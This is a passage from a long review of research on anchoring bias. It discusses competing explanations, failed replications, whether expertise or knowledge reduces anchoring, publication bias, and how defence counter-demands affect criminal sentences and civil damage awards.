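Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how large or small other numbers feel. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarises the idea: after someone considers a small number, large ones feel even larger. In the courtroom example, the judge thinks the theft deserves a fairly firm punishment, which she would normally express as six months. Next to nine, six feels lenient, so she writes down seven or eight. Her opinion of the crime has not changed, and she still knows that the dice are meaningless.

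On this account, knowing more about the case does not help, but familiarity with the scale might. A trial judge who has imposed hundreds of sentences measured in months should have a steadier sense of what six months means. But American trial judges gave much longer sentences when they answered in years than in months, so experience may give judges only a loose sense of the scale.

Scale distortion accounts for some results that selective accessibility has trouble explaining. Mochon and Frederick found that an anchor influenced people's estimates of a camera's price about as much when they had compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device as when they had compared it with the camera's own price. Facts that justify a high price for a GPS device should do little to help people price a camera.

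Trial judges who had just sentenced a killer gave longer sentences for a lesser crime. The facts of the killing did not fit the second case, but the number of years in the first sentence may have made a short second sentence feel too lenient.

### A number that is merely in mind

The simplest explanation is priming. The 9 from the dice is still active in the trial judge's memory when she looks for a number, so she writes down something near it, even though she knows the roll is meaningless. Expertise would then protect her only if her own figure came to mind just as readily.

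Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment that seems to support the priming explanation. People copied out five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579 and then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. Their estimates were higher than those of people who had copied words. But the same chapter gives two good reasons to doubt that priming explains ordinary anchoring. A suggested height for the Brandenburg Gate influences estimates of its width less than estimates of its height, though the effects should be equal if only the number mattered. Anchoring effects can also last a week, during which people encounter thousands of other numbers.

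The purest test of priming would be to flash numbers too briefly for people to notice. Experiments that did this reported anchoring effects, but according to Röseler and colleagues, a later attempt to replicate one of these experiments failed.

### Dice and incriminating words

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested selective accessibility directly in the fourth experiment of *Playing dice with criminal sentences*. Legal professionals again threw dice to set the prosecutor's demand in the shoplifting case and compared the demand with the sentence they thought right. Before choosing a sentence, they sorted words on a computer that stood for arguments in the case, pressing one key for incriminating arguments and another for exculpatory ones as quickly and accurately as they could.

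If considering a high demand brings incriminating facts to mind, people should then recognise incriminating words faster. Participants given a high demand did sort those words much faster than participants given a low one.

This is the best evidence that a random number can change what a legal professional is thinking about, but quicker sorting does not show that the arguments caused longer sentences. A high demand might also bring to mind the general idea of guilt, which would speed up presses of the incriminating key without making any particular fact about this shoplifter more prominent. The account also predicts that a low demand makes exculpatory arguments easier to think of, and Englich reports no result for those.

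### Replications that failed

The method came from a study of car prices in Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000). Participants said whether the average German car cost more or less than an anchor of 20,000 or 40,000 marks, and then decided as fast as possible whether strings of letters were words. They recognised names such as Mercedes and BMW faster after the high anchor, and names such as VW faster after the low one.

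Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, could not reproduce this kind of result. Four experiments with the same sort of test and a fifth with a different method found no evidence of selective accessibility. The researchers consider the anchoring effect itself remarkably robust, so the problem lies with selective accessibility as an explanation.

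They also think the reasoning behind some of the earlier tests was shaky, and advise against using this test to look for selective accessibility. That makes the failures less damaging to the theory, but it also weakens the earlier successes. Study 4 asked participants to evaluate the words and not just recognise them, but it relied on the same inference from reaction times, so it needs its own replication before it can count as strong evidence.

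Štěpán Bahník tested selective accessibility more directly in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021). He asked people to compare something with an anchor and then name an example from the same category. Selective accessibility predicts that someone who has just considered a high price for a car will tend to name an expensive car. The anchors did not influence the examples in this way.

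### Thirteen objects and a slot machine

Bahník also tested scale distortion. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021), 512 people in Prague compared the sizes of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a local bridge, with random numbers between 1 and 1,000 metres, which a simulated slot machine generated in front of them. They estimated the sizes only after making all 13 comparisons, and in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres always separated an anchor from its estimate.

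Moving from the lowest anchor to the highest raised estimates by 234 metres, an anchoring index of about 0.23, even though other numbers came after the anchor. If an anchor worked by distorting the scale, those later numbers should have overridden it, and the estimate people had given just before should have distorted the scale most. Its effect was only about a seventh as large as the anchor's and was not reliable across objects.

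Bahník acknowledges that the scale distortion theory could still hold if people formed a rough estimate during the comparison and remembered it, or if they treated each object as having its own scale. He also accepts that the theory explains well how one estimate influences the next. So it may describe what happens when a trial judge sentences one defendant after another, even if it does not explain why a dice roll affects a sentence.

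### Adjustment under time pressure

According to the adjustment account, people start at the anchor and move away from it, so those with less time should stop closer to it. Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total and found no such effect.

In one of four studies of time pressure and anchoring, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, either with no time limit or with two minutes for 30 rivers. High anchors raised estimates by 1,629 kilometres compared with low ones under time pressure and by 1,507 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In another, 368 people answered general knowledge questions. Those under pressure took about four seconds on average and the others about ten, but the anchors influenced both groups equally. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was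 0.02.

The results are strong evidence against slow, one-way adjustment, but weaker evidence against a quick search that stops at the edge of a plausible range. If the trial judge needs only two seconds to adjust from nine months to eight, a limit of seven seconds makes no difference. Röseler and colleagues used a limit of one second in one study, but the anchors had no significant effect even without time pressure, so there was no anchoring effect for the limit to increase.

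Under selective accessibility, time pressure should have had the opposite effect and reduced anchoring. People in a hurry have less time to collect facts that fit the anchor, and Mussweiler and colleagues argue that anchoring grows when people generate more such facts. The null results are therefore hard to explain under either theory, unless the two effects cancel out.

Röseler and colleagues want to abandon the current adjustment model but still consider adjustment the most promising approach. They suggest that people overshoot and come back instead of moving steadily away from the anchor. A trial judge might go from an anchor of nine months to five, decide that five is too lenient, and settle on seven. Someone who adjusts this way would not necessarily end closer to the anchor when time is short.

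### Which account the evidence favours

None of the four theories has enough support to count as the explanation of anchoring. In 2021 Bystranowski and colleagues judged that the evidence favoured neither selective accessibility nor scale distortion, and suggested that each might explain some aspects of the effect. The failed replications leave selective accessibility with little direct support beyond Study 4. Scale distortion does not easily explain why an anchor's effect can persist after a dozen other numbers, and priming does not easily explain why it can last a week.

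A revised form of adjustment is the best remaining explanation, though mostly by elimination, because the two-way version is still only a proposal. It keeps the most useful prediction for experts, which is that people with a narrow range of plausible answers should end up near their own figure wherever they start. That prediction depends on where the search stops, not on how long it takes. It fits the financial professionals and insurers who resisted anchors better, since they probably had a figure of their own. It also fits the trial judges who did not resist, because the law gave them a wide range and the case file did not narrow it much.

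### A changed belief or a shifted answer

The accounts also differ on what an anchor changes. Under selective accessibility, the trial judge who rolls a 9 comes to see the theft as more serious. That belief should influence her other decisions, such as the conditions of probation and how she describes the offence in her written reasons. Under scale distortion, she sees the theft as before and only the number of months goes up. Adjustment does not require a change of belief either, because she only has to choose a different number from a range she already found acceptable.

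One way to tell whether an anchor changes a judge's opinion or only her use of the scale is to ask a second question on another scale. If the anchor has made the trial judge think worse of the shoplifter, she should also order more hours of community service. Frederick and Mochon found that anchors usually do not carry over to a different scale. But Harris and Speekenbrink, in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (2016), found that they can under certain conditions, so a change in how people use one scale cannot explain every anchoring effect.

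The legal evidence is also mixed. In Chapman and Bornstein's personal injury case, larger claims made people more confident that the defendant had caused the injury, which is a change of belief. Yet Bystranowski and colleagues note that the larger claims raised awards without making the harm seem more severe. A model of punitive damages by Kahneman and others would explain how awards can rise in this way. It assumes that jurors largely agree on how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but have no fixed way of turning this into dollars, and that anchors mainly affect the conversion to dollars.

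The defendant serves the extra months whether the irrelevant number changed the trial judge's belief about the case or only the sentence she gave, but the remedy differs. If her belief changed, she needs to hear the facts she neglected. If only the sentence changed, reviewing the facts will not help, because her view of them was sound. She needs reference points, such as the sentences in comparable cases.

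A shifted answer should also matter less when the decision is a choice between options. In the study with the one-second limit, 60 participants saw a jumble of letters for two seconds and then chose which of two numbers was the correct count of the letter b. Before some trials they read a hint, for example that there were more than 15. The wrong option was always on the same side of the true count as the hint, but the hints did not make people choose it significantly more often. The sample was smaller than planned, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Similarly, the anchor changed the Iowa doctors' estimates of how likely an embolism was but not their decision to order tests, although most would probably have ordered tests anyway.

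## Whether expertise reduces anchoring

The adjustment account of anchoring suggests that people resist an anchor when they consider only a narrow range of answers plausible. Researchers who study expertise seldom measure that range. They usually compare members of a profession with outsiders, and sometimes teach people facts or ask how confident they are. Professional experience, domain knowledge and confidence often go together, but a person can have one without the others.

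Suppose a court has to sentence a woman for her twelfth theft. A trial judge with 20 years on the bench may never have handled such a case. A clerk who compiles the court's statistics may know that similar offenders usually get six months on probation, despite never having sentenced anyone. A first-year law student may be wrongly certain that the usual sentence is two years. If the prosecutor demands nine months, only the clerk has a reliable figure to compare it with.

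### Legal professionals and laypeople

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 legal studies covering 2,177 legal professionals and 6,372 laypeople. They expected professionals to resist anchors better, because legal training teaches people to set irrelevant information aside and past cases give them other numbers to think of.

Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople. In comparisons of an anchor with no anchor, the average d was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople. In comparisons of a high anchor with a low one, the averages were 0.84 and 0.94. If the two groups were equally susceptible to anchoring, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the first about three times in ten, and one at least as large as the second about half the time.

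This comparison measures legal education, not knowledge of what a case is worth. Bystranowski and colleagues counted anyone with a law degree as a professional, from trainees to international arbitrators. They also counted 244 law students as professionals, because too few studies had used students to make a separate group.

The two groups also decided different kinds of cases. Most of the laypeople played jurors, often awarding damages, whereas many of the professionals chose criminal sentences in the German experiments. Anchoring effects were larger in civil cases than in criminal ones (0.60 versus 0.46 compared with no anchor, and 1.00 versus 0.79 comparing high anchors with low ones). These differences are about as large as those between laypeople and professionals, so the type of case could explain the professionals' small advantage.

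If legal training taught people to ignore irrelevant numbers, professionals should have the clearest advantage over laypeople when the anchor is irrelevant. Bystranowski and colleagues did not compare the two groups at each level of relevance. But across the legal studies, irrelevant anchors had about as much effect as relevant ones, and many of the people exposed to them were judges and lawyers, including those who heard the journalist's question or the heckler, so legal training does not remove the effect.

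### Junior lawyers and students with the same case

A fairer test gives both groups the same case, as Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, did with 78 junior lawyers and 85 students of subjects other than law. Everyone read the shoplifting file from the dice experiment. They then spent about ten minutes describing a happy or a sad event in their own lives, supposedly to simulate a break in the hearing. Afterwards they learned that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation and that the defence asked for one month, and they passed sentence. These were the average sentences in months:

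| Group | Prosecutor demands 3 | Prosecutor demands 9 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, happy event | 5.02 | 5.28 | 0.04 |
| Students, sad event | 3.07 | 6.19 | 0.52 |
| Junior lawyers, happy event | 5.42 | 8.60 | 0.53 |
| Junior lawyers, sad event | 4.85 | 7.44 | 0.43 |

The demand influenced the lawyers in both moods but the students only after they had described a sad event. Englich and Soder had predicted this from selective accessibility, reasoning that happy people think less thoroughly and so collect fewer facts that fit the anchor, while experts process information in their own field the same way whatever their mood.

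The happy students are a weak basis for saying that experts are more anchored than novices. There were only about 21 of them per demand, so their true index could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. The interaction between expertise, mood and anchor was only just statistically significant, and the difference in anchoring between lawyers and students across both moods was not significant. The people who described a sad event rated their mood at 0.08 on average on a scale from −4 to 4, which is neutral rather than sad. In that ordinary mood, the lawyers had an index of 0.43 and the students 0.52, much like the agents and students in Tucson.

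Englich and Soder's second experiment comes closer to testing domain knowledge. They asked 120 students in Cologne to estimate either the rent of a student apartment, which they knew something about, or the height of the Brandenburg Gate, which they mostly did not. The anchors were 200 and 300 euros for the rent, and 10 and 50 metres for the gate. The anchoring index for the gate was 0.60 after a sad event and 0.21 after a happy one, and for the rent it was 0.27 and 0.39. Averaged across the two moods, the index was 0.40 for the gate and 0.33 for the rent, so anchoring was slightly weaker on the familiar question.

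However, students who live in student housing do not necessarily know the average rent. Even among those who had seen the same anchor, estimates typically differed from the average estimate by 30 to 50 euros, a large spread given that the two anchors were only 100 euros apart.

### Confidence without protection

The junior lawyers rated their certainty at 6.36 on a nine-point scale, and the students rated theirs at 4.82. But the prosecutor's demand influenced the lawyers' sentences at least as much as the students'. Englich and Soder call this greater certainty the only consistent difference between experts and non-experts in this line of research.

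This is odd under the weighting formula for listing prices. If the lawyers' certainty was justified, their index should have been lower than the students', unless they had more reason than the students to trust the prosecutor. They may have, since they knew from training that prosecutors propose sentences for a living. But trust cannot explain why lawyers in the dice experiment followed a number that did not come from an expert.

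Participants rated their certainty after seeing the prosecutor's demand, so the anchor may have made some lawyers more confident if it was close to the sentence they were already considering. Whatever the cause, a trial judge who feels certain has less reason to look up the sentences in comparable cases.

### A thesis that found more anchoring among experts

In the doctoral thesis *The Anchoring Effect*, Townson (2019) reached the opposite conclusion from Bystranowski and colleagues. Townson pooled 84 results from 9,813 participants, all from experiments that compared different anchors with one another. The average correlation between anchor and estimate was 0.504 in 14 studies of experts and 0.378 in 50 studies of amateurs (d of about 1.17 and 0.82), a statistically significant difference. In legal studies alone, the correlations were 0.439 for experts and 0.362 for amateurs.

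Townson concluded that expertise makes anchoring worse, and that the data conclusively rule out the idea that knowledge reduces it. The suggested reason is that experts compare the anchor with everything else they know, which brings to mind more facts that fit it.

But Townson counted people as experts if their occupation or background matched the question, rather than measuring what they knew. That criterion mostly measures professional experience. Bystranowski and colleagues treated law students as professionals, whereas Townson treated the 44 law students in Englich and Mussweiler's experiments as amateurs. Yet the eight legal studies of "experts" include Englich and Soder's students in Cologne, whose task was to estimate a rent.

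The result also depends heavily on one study, in which 191 Iowa doctors estimated the chance of an embolism. They make up about a quarter of Townson's experts, and their correlation of 0.73 is the highest of any expert group. Without them, the experts' average falls from 0.50 to about 0.43, and the remaining gap of about 0.05 between experts and amateurs could easily be due to chance.

The doctors' correlation is so high partly because their answers were similar to one another. The anchors moved the doctors' estimates about 1.4 times as far as the patients' in the parallel experiment, but the correlations, converted to d, are about 2.1 for the doctors and 0.6 for the patients, a ratio of 3.5. Shared training tends to make answers more similar, which raises both correlations and d, so these measures can make professionals look more anchored than amateurs even if the anchor moved both groups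 equally far.

### Experts and amateurs in the same experiment

Averages across different studies also mix up the people with the questions they answered. Townson's data include five pairs of groups that answered the same question, and these give a better comparison. They show the following correlations:

| Task | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, smaller Tucson study | 0.60 (21 agents) | 0.64 (48 students) |
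| House prices, larger Tucson study | 0.52 (47 agents) | 0.60 (54 students) |
| Stock returns | 0.27 (73 finance professionals) | 0.63 (139 students) |
| Sentence, after a demand by a computer science student | 0.42 (16 trial judges) | 0.37 (44 law students) |
| Sentence for shoplifting, both moods | 0.48 (78 junior lawyers) | 0.28 (85 students) |

Weighted by group size, the average is 0.43 for experts and 0.52 for amateurs, the reverse of Townson's result. But this depends on the stock returns experiment with finance professionals. Without it, the averages are 0.50 for experts and 0.45 for amateurs. Five comparisons are too few to settle whether professional experience matters on average.

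The experts did best on the question whose answer they were most likely to know. People who work in finance have a rough idea of what stocks return in the long run. Estate agents know local prices but must still work out what a particular house is worth, and they did only slightly better than students. Trial judges and lawyers did no better than students at sentencing, where there is no correct number to learn. This pattern suggests that expertise reduces anchoring to the extent that professionals have learned the quantity they have to estimate.

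### Teaching people the quantity

Comparing professionals with students can't establish whether expertise reduces anchoring, because the two groups also differ in age, income, motivation and much else. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving knowledge to some people and withholding it from others.

*Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two experiments of this kind. The researchers preregistered their predictions and analyses for both. They trained some participants to be experts at a perceptual estimation task and then exposed them to anchors. The trained participants anchored less than the novices in both experiments. More extreme anchors had stronger effects, but the relevance of the anchor made no difference. The results mostly fit scale distortion and the version of the adjustment account in which people stop adjusting at the edge of a plausible range.

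Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013), in *Knowledge matters*, also found that people anchored less on general-knowledge questions when they knew more about the topic, whether the researchers tested their knowledge or asked them to rate it. Americans and Indians tended to anchor less on questions about their own country than about the other's. In the last of the four studies, giving some participants information about the topic reduced their anchoring.

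In *Resisting anchoring effects*, Smith and Windschitl then asked which facts help, distinguishing metric knowledge, which concerns the size of the values, from mapping knowledge, which concerns how the items rank against one another. For example, knowing that most African countries have between two and 60 million people is metric knowledge, while knowing that Ghana has more people than Togo is mapping knowledge. In one study, participants who studied relevant information anchored less than those who studied irrelevant information, and the reduction was associated with their gains in metric knowledge. In another, participants studied one type of knowledge or the other, and only metric knowledge reduced anchoring.

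This distinction may explain why long experience does so little to protect trial judges from anchoring. If Rachlinski and colleagues are right that judges can rank crimes but cannot reliably turn the ranking into months or years, then judges have what Smith and Windschitl call good mapping knowledge and poor metric knowledge. Twenty years of sentencing will improve their ranking of crimes, but they get no feedback on whether a particular number was right. A table of sentences in comparable cases would give them the missing metric knowledge.

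*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes a much larger preregistered experiment, with 1,968 participants, that tested many influences on anchoring together. It also linked knowledge to anchoring: participants who rated their own knowledge higher anchored less. Anchors that gave little information about the quantity had a smaller effect, while extreme anchors and a distracting mental task increased anchoring. Paying people for accuracy made little or no difference.

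Self-rated knowledge partly measures confidence, and confidence did not protect the junior lawyers from anchoring. The metastudy alone therefore cannot show that knowledge reduced anchoring. But in *Knowledge matters* a test of knowledge gave the same result as self-ratings, and in the training experiments the researchers decided who became an expert. This evidence makes actual knowledge, rather than confidence, the more likely cause.

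### Evidence that knowledge or training did not help

*What have I just done?* (Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz, 2015) found that anchors influenced people's judgments of what they had just done as much as their judgments of what others had done. People should know their own recent behaviour better than anyone else's, so this result is a problem for the knowledge account, but a smaller one than it first appears. One of the questions was how many stairs the person had just climbed, and few people count stairs, so climbing them provides little metric knowledge.

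Breyer and colleagues gave 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, medical scenarios that included an earlier assessment as the anchor. The anchoring effect did not vary significantly with level of training. Participants relied on the anchor more when it came from someone with greater expertise, which is reasonable for a doctor reading a specialist's opinion.

Null results like this one are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers measure an individual's susceptibility to anchoring badly. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that most tasks have very low reliability. A person who scores high on one set of questions may well score low on the next. This hides real relationships:

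observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose the true correlation between years of training and anchoring is −0.3 and the reliability of the anchoring score is 0.2. Even if researchers record years of training perfectly, they should expect to observe a correlation of only about −0.13. A study with 124 participants would detect a correlation that small about three times in ten. Unreliable scores are less of a problem for experiments that compare group averages, which is another reason to give more weight to the training experiments.

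One finding suggests that professional experience can help outside the expert's own field. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* (2019) had 400 estate agents respond to the asking price of either a house or a motor yacht. As in the earlier experiments on opening offers, overly precise prices backfired with experts, for yachts as well as houses. Estate agents do not usually know what yachts cost, so they must have drawn on general negotiating experience.

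Experience seems to have taught experts to distrust a seller who names an overly exact price. It would not necessarily help them resist the influence of a plausible round number or a number from a pair of dice.

### Studies that never appeared

Publication bias affects all of these averages. Bystranowski and colleagues looked for it with the trim-and-fill method. Small studies scatter more widely around the true effect than large ones, but without publication bias they should scatter about equally in both directions. If small studies with small effects are missing, the method adds an imaginary counterpart for each unmatched study with a large effect and recalculates the average. It added 14 effects to each of the two sets of comparisons, which lowered the average d to the corrected figures of 0.40 and 0.62.

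That studies are missing is an inference, and the unpublished studies that Bystranowski and colleagues found do not clearly support it. In comparisons with a control group, ten unpublished effects averaged 0.73 and the published ones 0.54. In comparisons between high and low anchors, three unpublished effects averaged 0.81 and the published ones 0.92. Small studies may have larger effects for other reasons, such as simpler materials that make the anchor stand out.

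Two other meta-analyses estimated how many missing studies with no effect it would take to cancel out or greatly reduce their results. For negotiations, Orr and Guthrie estimated 113. Townson calculated that 253 missing studies with a correlation of zero would lower the average from 0.401, across the 84 known studies, to 0.10. These numbers are good evidence that anchoring is real, but they don't show how large it is, because far fewer missing studies could cut the average by a third.

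Publication bias probably distorts the comparison of experts with amateurs as well. Professionals are hard to recruit, so the average study in Townson's data had about 55 participants for experts and about 130 for amateurs. A correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant with 55 people, but only about 0.17 with 130. If researchers tend to publish only significant results, the published effects will be more inflated for experts, which would make expertise look less useful against anchoring than it is.

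### Random numbers and the dice

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, is the broadest meta-analysis of anchoring. It covers 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compared high anchors with low ones. The average effect was 0.825 in Hedges' g (d with a small correction for sample size). Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect remained large after they allowed for it. About 94 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so 0.825 is a poor prediction of the effect in any particular situation.

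Anchors had smaller effects or none when they were random numbers, numbers that happened to be in view, or numbers on a different dimension from the estimate, such as a height before a question about width. An earlier version of the work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, listed knowledge among the things that reduce anchoring, but the summary of the final version leaves it out. The earlier version also included an experiment with 1,968 participants, apparently the same one as the metastudy, so the two should not count as independent support for the role of knowledge.

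Random numbers usually have less influence than other anchors. But the dice experiment, the most famous evidence that a meaningless number can influence legal professionals, had an effect size of 0.80, almost the same as the average for all anchors. Either the dice had an unusually strong effect or the experiment overstated it, as small experiments often do.

To estimate how much to discount the dice result, suppose that random numbers have an average effect of 0.4 and that the true effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 52 participants, the standard error of the dice result is about 0.29, almost the same as that standard deviation, so the best estimate is about halfway between the average and the result, at about 0.6.

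*Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (Replication Index, 2021) reanalysed studies in which the number merely happened to be present, such as the number on a football player's jersey. An earlier meta-analysis had found an effect of 0.40 even after correcting for publication bias. The reanalysis coded the studies differently and found an effect close to zero, in line with a large replication that found 0.04. The post concludes that there is no empirical support for the idea that irrelevant numbers bias judgment.

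The reanalysis justifies caution about corrected averages, including the 0.40 and 0.62 for legal decisions, because two corrections of nearly the same studies gave such different answers. But its conclusion is too broad. The junior lawyers wrote the total of the dice into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand, rather than merely seeing it, and it was in months, like the sentence they had to choose. Bahník's participants in Prague also compared random numbers with the quantity they were estimating, and the numbers influenced their estimates.

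The dice probably influenced the lawyers, but by less than the published result suggests. If the true effect size was 0.6, the three-month gap between the lawyers who threw a 3 and those who threw a 9 would shrink to a little over two months.

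## Whether the other side can cancel an anchor

In a trial, the defence can answer the prosecutor's demand or the sum a plaintiff claims. It can offer a counter-anchor, a second number meant to offset the first, or argue that the first number is wrong.

A reply can offset an anchor without making people any less sensitive to anchors. Suppose a trial judge would impose 20 months if nobody named a number, and each demand she hears shifts the sentence towards it by three tenths of its distance from 20 months. A prosecutor who asks for 40 months raises the sentence to 26, and a defence request for no prison brings it back to 20. But if the prosecutor had asked for 60 months, the same defence request would have brought the sentence down only to 26, because the judge is still as sensitive to demands as before.

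### The defence lawyer's own number

The defence can offset the prosecutor's demand only if it chooses its own number independently. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005), in *The Last Word in Court*, tested whether it does. They gave 42 legal professionals the rape case from the earlier experiments, with a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months, and asked them to act as the defence lawyer and recommend a sentence. The recommendations ranged from acquittal to 30 months and were higher after the 34-month demand, a large effect (d = 1.25).

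The researchers also asked the participants about their strategy. According to Englich, nobody reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. Instead, they said they had presented information to counter the prosecution, pressed for probation, or asked for an acquittal or the lowest possible sentence. Englich suggests that lawyers notice that they are trying to rebut an opponent but not that the opponent has already influenced them.

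A denial is weak evidence by itself, as the estate agents in Tucson showed. The lawyers may also have had a sensible reason to ask for more. If they wanted the lowest sentence a court might accept, they could have taken a demand for 34 months as a sign that the case looked serious. Whether the shift was a bias or a tactic, the defence's opposition was weakest when the prosecutor asked for the longest sentence.

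In the second part of the experiment, another 42 participants, all judges or prosecutors, took the role of the trial judge. Each saw one of the prosecutor's demands and the recommendation of a defence lawyer who had seen the same demand. Sentences ranged from six months on probation to 48 months in prison, and were longer after the higher demand (d = 1.06). The demand influenced participants experienced in criminal cases about as much as the others, though the experienced participants were more confident in their sentences.

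Englich and colleagues conclude that the prosecutor's high demand raised the sentence partly by raising the defence's recommendation. In a later review, Englich attributes most of the effect to the defence. A sample of 42 is too small to measure precisely how much of the influence came through the defence. Every participant also saw a defence recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether the sentences would have differed even more without one.

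### Two demands in a manslaughter case

Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, avoided the problem of drift by setting both demands themselves. They recruited 475 German law students, mostly from advanced lectures in criminal law, who knew the law but had no experience as judges. The students read a file about a man who found his partner kissing someone else in a bar and killed the other man by hitting him on the head with a bottle. German law allows a wide range of sentences for manslaughter, so the researchers could vary the demands widely and still keep them plausible.

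Each student read the closing arguments of both sides, either with the prosecution first or with the defence first. These were the results in months:

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 | 14.1 and 21.1 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 | 26.7 and 26.3 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 30.9 and 28.4 |

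When the prosecution asked for 48 months more and the defence still asked for 75 months, the law students' average sentence rose by about 14 months, an anchoring index of 0.29. The young German trial judges who saw a prosecutor's demand in the 2001 experiment had an index of 0.31. The cases and participants differ too much for an exact comparison, but the defence's request does not seem to have made the students unusually resistant to the prosecution's anchor.

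The defence's number had at least as much influence as the prosecution's. When the defence lowered its demand by 48 months, the average sentence fell by about 17.5 months, an anchoring index of 0.37. That more than offset the prosecution's increase.

By these figures, the defence has to lower its demand by about 0.8 months for each month that the prosecution adds, just to keep the sentence where it was. Englich's defence lawyers did the opposite. If a defence lawyer instead raises the recommendation by a third of a month for each month the prosecutor adds, the prosecutor's total influence increases:

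0.29 + 0.37 × ⅓ = 0.41 months of sentence per month demanded

A truthful reply would not cancel the anchor either. Suppose the right sentence is 90 months and the prosecution asks for 153. If the same proportions hold, a defence that asks for 90 will get a sentence of about 108. To get 90, it would have to ask for about 40, which is nearly as far from the right sentence as the prosecution's demand.

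The demands of 105 and 75 months have the same midpoint as those of 153 and 27, and the average sentences were similar, but individual sentences were much more scattered when the demands were further apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students adjusted from the prosecution's number and others from the defence's. The same scatter would arise if every student considered both numbers but students differed in how much weight they gave each. In either case, when a defence lawyer answers an extreme demand with an equally extreme one, the sentence is fair only on average and depends more on which trial judge hears the case.

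It can be rational for a trial judge to be influenced by both sides' demands, since a judge who expects the two sides to exaggerate equally in opposite directions can learn something from the midpoint.

### Whether it matters who speaks first

The defence speaks last in a German criminal trial, an order meant to help the defendant. Englich argues that it helps the prosecutor instead, because the defence lawyer and the judge both hear the prosecutor's proposed sentence first.

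Englich's review describes two experiments with Viola Rost that support this. In one, participants heard the same two demands in a rape case and gave lower sentences when the defence's came first. In the other, they sentenced the shoplifter after the prosecution had asked for three or nine months and the defence for one. The prosecution's demand influenced the sentence only when it came first.

Imhoff and Nickolaus found no such effect. Averaged over their three pairs of demands, sentences were 0.2 months longer when the prosecution spoke first. That figure is uncertain by about four and a half months in either direction, so a large effect of order is unlikely, at least for written demands in this case. The students could turn back to the first demand before they decided, which may have weakened any advantage of speaking first or last. But trial judges take notes, so they can also look back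 at the first demand.

This is better evidence than the experiments with Rost, for which Englich's review gives no sample sizes or averages. Imhoff and Nickolaus also registered their predictions in advance and left out the comparative question that Englich's group often asked.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if speaking order influences the second speaker more than the trial judge. Imhoff and Nickolaus wrote the defence's demand themselves, so hearing the prosecution first could not change it. They doubt that experienced lawyers would let a prosecutor influence their number, but the 2005 experiment is direct evidence that this can happen. Letting the defence speak first would keep the prosecutor from influencing its number, though the prosecutor's demand might then move towards the defence's. A court could avoid both problems by having each side write down its demand before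 hearing the other's. The experiments on order have not tested this.

### Ignoring the number, attacking it, or naming another

Defence lawyers in civil cases also worry that naming a number may seem like an admission of fault, for example if they say that the defendant did nothing wrong and then say that $50,000 would be enough. Some therefore offer no figure in response to the plaintiff's.

Campbell and colleagues tested this in a jury simulation published in 2016. Laypeople acting as jurors saw a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for non-financial harm such as pain. The defence ignored the demand, attacked it as outrageous, or argued that any award should be only $50,000. None of these strategies was effective against the $5 million demand, and they differed somewhat in how well they worked against the $250,000 demand.

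The counter-anchor did not make jurors more likely to hold the defendant liable, so the lawyers' main reason for avoiding it seems mistaken. The higher demand slightly reduced the plaintiff's chance of winning, but the increase in awards far outweighed this. Bystranowski and colleagues give two effect sizes for high versus low demands in this study, 1.71 and 1.19, both well above the average for legal studies.

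In a 2018 experiment that also used laypeople, Stein and Drouin compared replies that ignored the anchor, identified it or countered it. Bystranowski and colleagues describe the study as an attempt to make people aware of anchoring. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by d = 0.25 when the reply ignored the anchor, 0.21 when it identified the anchor and 0.76 when it countered it, with roughly 120 people in each comparison.

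Exposing the tactic therefore made almost no difference compared with saying nothing. This fits Wilson and colleagues' earlier finding that people remained just as anchored after being warned about the effect and its direction. The counter-anchor left the largest gap, which is more surprising, but the difference between 0.25 and 0.76 is on the edge of statistical significance and could be due to chance.

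The choice of counter-anchor may matter too. In an unpublished 2007 study by Decker, a defendant's figure of zero had an effect of 0.09 on awards compared with a control group, while a figure of 80,000 had an effect of 0.11 and one of 200,000 an effect of 0.41. Imhoff and Nickolaus raise a similar question about German criminal trials, where a defence lawyer must choose between asking for an acquittal and asking for a low sentence. A request for acquittal may not work as an anchor the way a low number does.

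Some plaintiffs' lawyers try to keep low numbers out of the courtroom. *Requesting Less, Winning More* (Shaw and Larson, 2026) describes American cases in which the plaintiff withdrew the claim for medical bills shortly before the jury could hear about it. The bills were then irrelevant, so the court ordered both sides not to mention them. The plaintiffs gave up a small sum, but the defence could no longer use the bills as a low anchor. Shaw and Larson report that large awards often followed. That does not show that the tactic caused them, because lawyers may use it mainly when they already expect a large award.

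### Why the pooled results disagree

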